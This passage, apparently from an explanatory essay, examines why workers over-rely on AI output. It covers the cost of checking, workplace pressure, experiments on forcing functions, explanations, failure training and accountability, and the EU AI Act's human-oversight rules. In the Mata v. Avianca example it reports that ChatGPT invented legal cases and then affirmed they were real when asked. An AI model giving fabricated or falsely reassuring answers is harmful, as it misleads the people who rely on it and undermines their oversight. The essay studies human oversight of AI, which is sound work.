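Under this inequality, private incentives seem to explain this behaviour better for minor work than for major work. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 30% chance that an output is wrong, a check would cost her $10 and find 60% of errors, and she bears 5% of the loss. If an error would cause a $500 loss, checking saves her $4.50 on average, so she skips it. If it would cause a $5,000 loss, checking saves her $45, so it is in her own interest to check. If people often use suspect output in important work, they must bear almost none of the loss, face severe time pressure, or misjudge their own interests. GoTo didn't publish how important the work was.

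### What pressure does and doesn't explain

Among GoTo's employees, 60% said they feel pressure to use AI to be more productive, rising to 76% among Gen Z, and 47% said their AI use counts in their performance reviews. YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI* suggests that compulsion is much less common, since only 25% of the British workers who use AI said they do so because their employer makes them.

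Both results can be true. A worker may have started using AI because it is convenient and still feel that her manager expects her to work faster and faster. The samples also differ a lot in AI use. 82% of GoTo's knowledge workers use AI, compared with 32% of YouGov's British workers, most of whom use it for "very little" of their job.

Employers can press workers to use AI without pressing them to skip checks. A law firm could require its staff to draft with AI and give them two hours to verify each draft. But if the employer is already counting on AI to save time, each check makes the worker look less productive than expected.

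Pressure at work can cause reliance without trust, but when it keeps workers quiet about AI's errors, it can also cause overtrust. In GoTo's survey, 31% of employees said there is unspoken pressure to trust AI and keep quiet about its mistakes, and 14% said they had reported an AI error and been told to stay quiet. If the analyst's colleagues have found six false growth rates this year and mentioned none of them, she will underestimate *p*. She may then decide not to check, which would be rational if her estimate were right.

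Asking a colleague is often the quickest check, but it can also carry a social risk. *Increased AI usage is making younger workers more afraid of saying 'I don't know'* (Cawley, 2026) describes a survey by the company Use.AI in which 56% of 10,417 working adults felt that saying "I don't know" is now a risk. Even a 30-second question to the person at the next desk may feel risky to a new employee who wants to look competent.

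Some employers have the opposite problem, with staff spending a lot of time checking AI output. A survey of 1,000 business decision-makers, covered in Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster*, found that UK employees spend almost as long checking AI as using it. UnlikelyAI, an AI company, commissioned the survey, and decision-makers may not know how their staff spend their time. In WalkMe's August poll, which Lichtenberg reported, half of workers said they had spent longer trying to get AI to do a task than it would have taken them by hand.

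When workers don't check AI output, they can also leave that work to their colleagues. According to GoTo, 59% of employees now have to review AI-generated content from coworkers or people who report to them, and 77% said it takes longer to review than human work. If the analyst saves $10 by sending her summary unchecked, and her manager then spends $25 finding the source of each figure, the company loses $15 even if no error reaches a client.

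### Why a better AI can mean less effort

As an AI makes fewer errors, each check is worth less. Suppose an error costs $1,000 and a $10 check catches 60% of errors. With an error rate of 2%, a check prevents an average of $12 in losses, so the worker checks, and 8 of the 20 errors in 1,000 outputs get past her. If a new model halves the error rate, a check prevents only $6 in losses, so she stops checking, and all 10 errors get through. The finished work now contains more errors, but the total cost per output, including checks, has dropped from $18 to $10, so the new model is still the better choice.

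In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied this effect with 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided which applicants to interview, judging only their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's actual mathematics score.

He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one of three versions: a perfect one, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, and a "bad" one, about 75%. Recruiters had to click on sections of an application to read them, which let him measure their effort as well as their time. They earned their usual hourly rate, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

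Recruiters with the good AI spent less time and effort on applications than those with the bad AI, and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. They also made less accurate decisions. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

The recruiters did not overestimate the AI. The instructions stated how accurate it was, and in eight practice rounds with it the recruiters saw whether they had decided correctly. They had good reason to make less effort with the better AI. If the bonus rose evenly with accuracy over the 32 applications that counted, each correct decision was worth about 63 cents. Reading an application carefully, if that always gave the right answer, would have added about 16 cents to the average bonus with the bad AI and 9 cents with the good one.

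Dell'Acqua's mathematical model works in the same way. A recruiter can follow the AI or make the effort to learn the right answer with certainty, and she makes the effort only if the chance that the AI is wrong is large enough. If avoiding the effort is worth a tenth as much to her as a right decision, she accepts an assessment of an applicant that the AI makes with 95% confidence and checks one it makes with 80% confidence. A more precise AI makes high-confidence assessments more often, so she checks less often. The model shows that this can make the final decisions worse, but it assumes that effort always leads to the right answer, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification.

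Business school professor Ethan Mollick's popular account of the experiment describes the recruiters with good AI as having become "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment". Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes that account and asks whether things might go better with the human asleep at the wheel. The question is fair, because a recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the good AI would have been right about 85% of the time. Recruiters with the bad AI could have beaten that only by improving on their own AI by more than 10 points. If they didn't, the recruiters with the good AI must have lost accuracy by overruling it on the wrong applications, which laziness can't explain.

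### Making the check cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested more directly whether the effort of checking matters. Earlier experiments had found that people accept an AI's wrong answers just as often with an explanation as without one. The researchers suspected that reading those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had no reason to read them.

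In one set of experiments, 731 people looked for the way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI, which suggested one of four exits and was wrong about a fifth of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it by eye could catch the mistake.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, people accepted wrong exits less often when the path was highlighted. Solving a maze that size without help takes a lot of work, and following a highlighted path takes much less.

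Another group saw the same path as a written list of steps, such as "left, up, right". They over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who had no explanation. The list contained the same information as the highlighted path, but using it meant tracing every step by hand. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Each person saw only about three wrong answers, so the true rate of accepting them could still be several percent.

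Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward. People accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The study's basic pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, if the AI is wrong one time in five, a perfect check is worth about 30 seconds of a person's time for the 50-cent bonus and less than one second for the one-cent bonus.

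These results support the cost explanation better than the surveys do, because the researchers changed the cost and the reward directly and over-reliance changed as predicted. They also tried to keep trust from affecting the results, for example by never stating how accurate the AI was. But a maze has visible walls, so people can check a highlighted path against them. If an AI explains its 14% figure by citing strong demand and new entrants, the analyst can't tell from the explanation that the figure should be 4%. A link to the exact table in the source would be more like the highlighted path.

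### Two kinds of public failure

In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to Australia's employment department on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that didn't exist, including a book credited to one of his colleagues, and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that its team had used GPT-4o, but it didn't publicly confirm that the AI had caused the errors. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

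The original report listed 141 references, of which 127 remained in the corrected version. Looking up all 141 at three minutes each would have taken about seven hours. At a hypothetical A$200 an hour, that would have cost about A$1,400, or 0.3% of the fee. The check was clearly worth it to Deloitte, but it may not have seemed so to an employee with a deadline who didn't expect anyone to read the reference list. Rudge could check with almost no effort because he knew his colleague's work.

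Court filings with invented citations are harder to explain by the cost of checking. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Looking up a case takes perhaps two minutes, or $10 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, and almost always shows whether it exists. If a false citation leads to a $5,000 loss, checking saves money on average when more than one citation in 500 is false. Even if a lawyer expected only one invented case in ten to be noticed, checking would save money when more than one citation in 50 was false.

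One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. He had put *p* in the inequality at almost zero, which is overtrust. He did check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, which took seconds but had almost no chance of finding the error.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI, mostly false citations. It had about 500 cases in November 2025 and more than 1,000 by spring 2026. Many involve people who represented themselves, who may take much longer than a lawyer to look up a case.

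The database can't show how often people catch such errors, because it leaves out invented citations that a paralegal deletes before filing and those that both the judge and the opposing lawyer miss. 1,000 recorded cases would mean about 1,100 filings with invented citations if courts notice 90% of them, and 10,000 if they notice 10%. The rise since November may also reflect judges who have learned to look for them. Deloitte's report has the same limitation, because its errors became public only after a reader happened to recognise a colleague's name beside a book she had never written.

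## What has reduced over-reliance in tests

Each remedy that researchers have tried also tests an explanation of over-reliance. If workers pass on false figures because they have no view of their own to compare with the AI's, asking for their view first should help. Letting them see the AI fail should help if they pass on the figures because they have never seen it fail. These tests are imperfect because a remedy can work for a reason nobody intended. For example, a 30-second delay before the AI's answer might give people time to think, or it might irritate them into ignoring the answer.

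### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose the AI gives the analyst 100 growth figures, of which 90 are correct. Her *over-reliance rate* is the share of the 10 wrong figures that she uses. Her *under-reliance rate* is the share of the 90 correct ones that she rejects. Overall agreement, the share of all 100 that she uses, depends on both rates.

Her employer considers two training courses, each of which would lower her agreement with the AI from 97% to 87%:

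| | Correct figures she uses (of 90) | Wrong figures she uses (of 10) | Figures right in the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88 | 9 | 90 |
| After course A | 79 | 8 | 88 |
| After course B | 86 | 1 | 95 |

The last column is based on the assumption that she finds the right number for 70% of the figures she rejects. Course A makes her more suspicious of all the figures, so she rejects nine more good ones and only one more bad one. Course B teaches her to recognise the bad figures. The two courses would look equally successful in a study that reported only agreement.

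In most experiments, the over-reliance rate includes wrong answers that people would have given anyway. Researchers can separate these out by recording each person's answer before showing them the AI's. Someone who then switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one has over-relied on it, and someone who keeps a wrong answer when the AI is right has under-relied on it. But answering first may change how much people rely on the AI, so this way of measuring over-reliance might also reduce it.

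### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

Medicine and aviation use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt quick judgments. Researchers call these *cognitive forcing functions*. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them on 199 people recruited online.

Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would save, but on a quarter of the questions it had overlooked the main ingredient. Some people saw its suggestion at once. The forcing designs made people choose first and then let them revise, made them wait 30 seconds, or showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button. These are the results for picking the ingredient to remove:

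| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. On the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, the share who followed a wrong suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

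Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people using forcing designs must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages in *To Trust or to Think* imply a drop from about 72% to 67% on those questions, though this could be chance. If the drop is real, forcing designs raise accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lower it by 5 when the AI is right, so they improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that errs on one question in ten, they would lower overall accuracy by 2 or 3 points. They might still be worth using where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

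People's ratings of their trust in the AI didn't differ significantly between the designs. This suggests that the forcing designs worked mainly by helping people form their own view to compare with the AI's suggestion. In the version with the button, though, some people may have followed fewer wrong suggestions because they never clicked it. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't particularly support having people decide first over making them wait.

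The forcing designs were more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The more people liked a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. An employer who chooses a design by asking staff which they prefer may therefore pick the one that reduces over-reliance least.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested thinking prompts on tasks closer to the analyst's work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI supplied a plan and a draft based on it. The researchers had put an error, such as a missing step, into three of the five plans. After reading the plan and draft, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did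 both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

The researchers then read each person's written feedback to see whether they had spotted the error, or had objected to a draft that had none. The group that looked for assumptions over-relied least and the "what if" group most, a statistically significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed", so there is no firm evidence that looking for assumptions beats having no prompt. There is also no sign that this prompt made people needlessly suspicious. The group that used it rejected sound drafts least often, though the differences on that measure weren't significant.

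A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. The odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as without it (odds ratio 0.45), although that group had ranked first in the raw results. The order of all four groups was reversed, and the tasks with errors, which had been harder in the raw results, appeared easier. This pattern would be expected if the model had mistakenly been set up to predict inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. In that case, the odds of accurate feedback would be about 2.2 times as high with the prompt as without it, but if there was no mistake, the prompt may have done harm.

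In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. After reading the prompt about assumptions, the participant went back to one step and noticed that it was written as if the AI had information that nobody had given it. Such prompts are meant to work this way, but one interview can't show how often they do.

### Training with real failures

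In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's simulated process plant, people who had seen a diagnostic aid give false diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, tested the same kind of training for a different failure, in which the aid gives no warning when something is wrong.

The results cover 23 engineering students, who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults in training.

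In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. The groups were small, so these percentages represent about eight people and two people, but the difference is still unlikely to be due to chance.

When the aid missed another fault later, the gap had almost disappeared, at 22% and 18%. The warned students seem to have learned from a single failure on the job what the others had learned in training. The training therefore helped mainly with the first failure. That matters much more if the first failure is a crash or a ruined client relationship than if it is a typing error in an internal note.

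What the students learned also didn't carry over to other kinds of failure. At the end of the session the aid gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with similar rates in both groups. In the earlier experiment, people who had received false diagnoses likewise did not watch more closely for faults that the aid failed to announce. By analogy, a course that shows analysts invented citations may not help them notice that a summary has left out the market's largest competitor.

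On earlier faults, students who rejected the false diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings, while those who accepted it had checked only 49%. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong, so failure training that only gets people to check more would not have helped them.

Students who had experienced failures in training opened about a third more readings in quiet periods (19 a minute instead of 14), so they did extra work even when nothing was wrong. Bahner and colleagues didn't count how often people rejected a correct diagnosis, so the training may also have caused some under-reliance.

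### Accountability, money and feedback

When a worker's errors have little effect on her, one remedy is to hold her accountable for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this with students in a simulated flight task. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

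Skitka and colleagues attributed the omission errors to lapses of vigilance, and the commission errors to a failure to take in the other information combined with a belief that the aid's judgment was better. Accountability can plausibly help with vigilance, because someone who expects to explain a missed warning has a reason to keep looking. It's less obvious how accountability would correct a mistaken belief about the aid, except by getting people to look at the evidence against it.

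Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested the same remedy on professional pilots, who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had told them they were, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives and their own, so an experimenter's request for an explanation may add little. An office worker whose employer has never asked who checked a figure may be more like the students. The finding about pilots who felt accountable is weaker evidence because Mosier and colleagues made that comparison after the fact. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

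Money can also give people a stake in being right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, money and immediate feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected the chatbot's faulty answers. These incentives also raised accuracy when the chatbot was correct, and by more than they did for people working alone, so the effect was more than general suspicion of the chatbot.

Because the experiment combined money with feedback, it can't show which of the two reduced over-reliance. Feedback alone might have been enough, since it revealed within a few puzzles that the assistant was often wrong, much as failures in training did for the engineering students. Experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues and by Vasconcelos and colleagues showed that money alone can reduce over-reliance. But the small payments that Marcoccia and colleagues offered reduced it only somewhat, so feedback may account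 for a good part of the larger effect in this experiment.

An employer can copy the bonus more easily than the feedback, but a manager could give similar feedback by having someone check ten of last month's summaries in full and show the analyst the errors.

### Explanations and statements of confidence

According to Buçinca and colleagues, adding explanations doesn't seem to reduce over-reliance, and some studies suggest that it increases it, even though seeing a bad reason should help people catch a wrong answer. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, tested explanations on tasks where the people and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and the human-AI teams did no better overall.

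One reason, which Ghosh and colleagues take from earlier research, is that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. The analyst may then find the 14% more convincing just because it comes with reasons.

Withholding part of an explanation can work better. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Both experiments showed people a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

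Explanations may reduce over-reliance when they leave a person some of the checking to do and make that part easy. This would reconcile the benefit of partial explanations, which leave the reader more to do, with the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped when they made checking easier. A full explanation can be accepted at a glance, so the person does no checking, while a long written list of steps is hard to check. Nobody seems to have tested this idea directly.

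A statement of confidence is shorter than an explanation and needs less interpretation. One version of the meal experiment added the line "The AI is X% confident in its suggestion" whenever the AI was uncertain. People who saw this line did not differ significantly from people who saw only the explanation.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had more success with ordinary language in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. They asked 404 people medical questions, and some of them could see answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When those answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues think the improvement came from reduced over-reliance on incorrect answers, though some over-reliance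 remained.

Such phrases help at work only if they appear where the errors are. Suppose 10 of 100 figures are wrong and the AI marks 20 as doubtful. If the marked figures include 8 of the wrong ones, an analyst who checks all 20 can catch those 8 errors. If the marks are random, she catches 2 on average, and she may trust the other 80 figures more because they are unmarked. Ibrahim and colleagues report that researchers still have trouble reliably estimating a language model's uncertainty, more than they had with earlier kinds of predictive software.

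### Whether awareness is enough

Telling people about automation bias is the easiest remedy to try, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes from the older research that training and instructions can't prevent it. There is good reason to expect this, because a worker who knows that people over-rely on AI still doesn't know which of today's figures is wrong and has no more time to find out. If she tries to be more careful in general, she may end up like the analyst after course A.

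Several experiments fit this argument. The engineering students who missed the first silent failure had all heard a warning. So had the students in Skitka's earlier flight task, who still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. Similarly, far more people in F-Secure's consumer survey accepted responsibility for checking a chatbot's answers than regularly checked them.

But everyone in both experiments got the warning. The results show that many people make errors despite a warning, but not whether more people would make them without one. To measure the warning's effect, researchers have to withhold it from some participants.

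Two studies of crews tested training about automation bias, and their results differed. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that the training reduced commission errors among students but not omission errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, gave similar training to professional pilots and also tried on-screen prompts to verify the automation's output. Neither the training nor the prompts had any effect.

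An instruction from a machine reminds people of their training and prompts them to check the gauges, but they get no such reminder when the machine gives no instruction. This would explain the split in the students' results. An analyst who has taken a course on automation bias might likewise question the 14% figure more often and still miss a risk that the summary never mentions. The pilots may have had less to gain because they already knew about the problem. On this evidence, "awareness alone changes little" is a fair summary for omissions and for experienced professionals, but it is too strong for novices who receive wrong advice.

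Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The duty falls on providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

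Article 26 separately requires an employer that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules would cover recruiters like those in Dell'Acqua's experiment if they worked in the EU, but not the analyst, because summarising a market for a client isn't a high-risk use.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery.

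Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that a duty on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual but doesn't set the recruiter's quota. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of requiring awareness of it. The experiments give their objection some support, since the larger effects came from changing what people encountered or had at stake. But the Act's wording allows for more than a warning. A provider could "enable" awareness by supplying practice cases in which the system fails in different ways, since the engineering students learned only about the kind of failure they had seen.

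Article 14 goes further for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as a face. The user may not act on a result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The results from the student crews are a reason for caution, because pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events and to follow wrong instructions. But those pairs worked side by side, and each person may have assumed that the other was watching the gauges.
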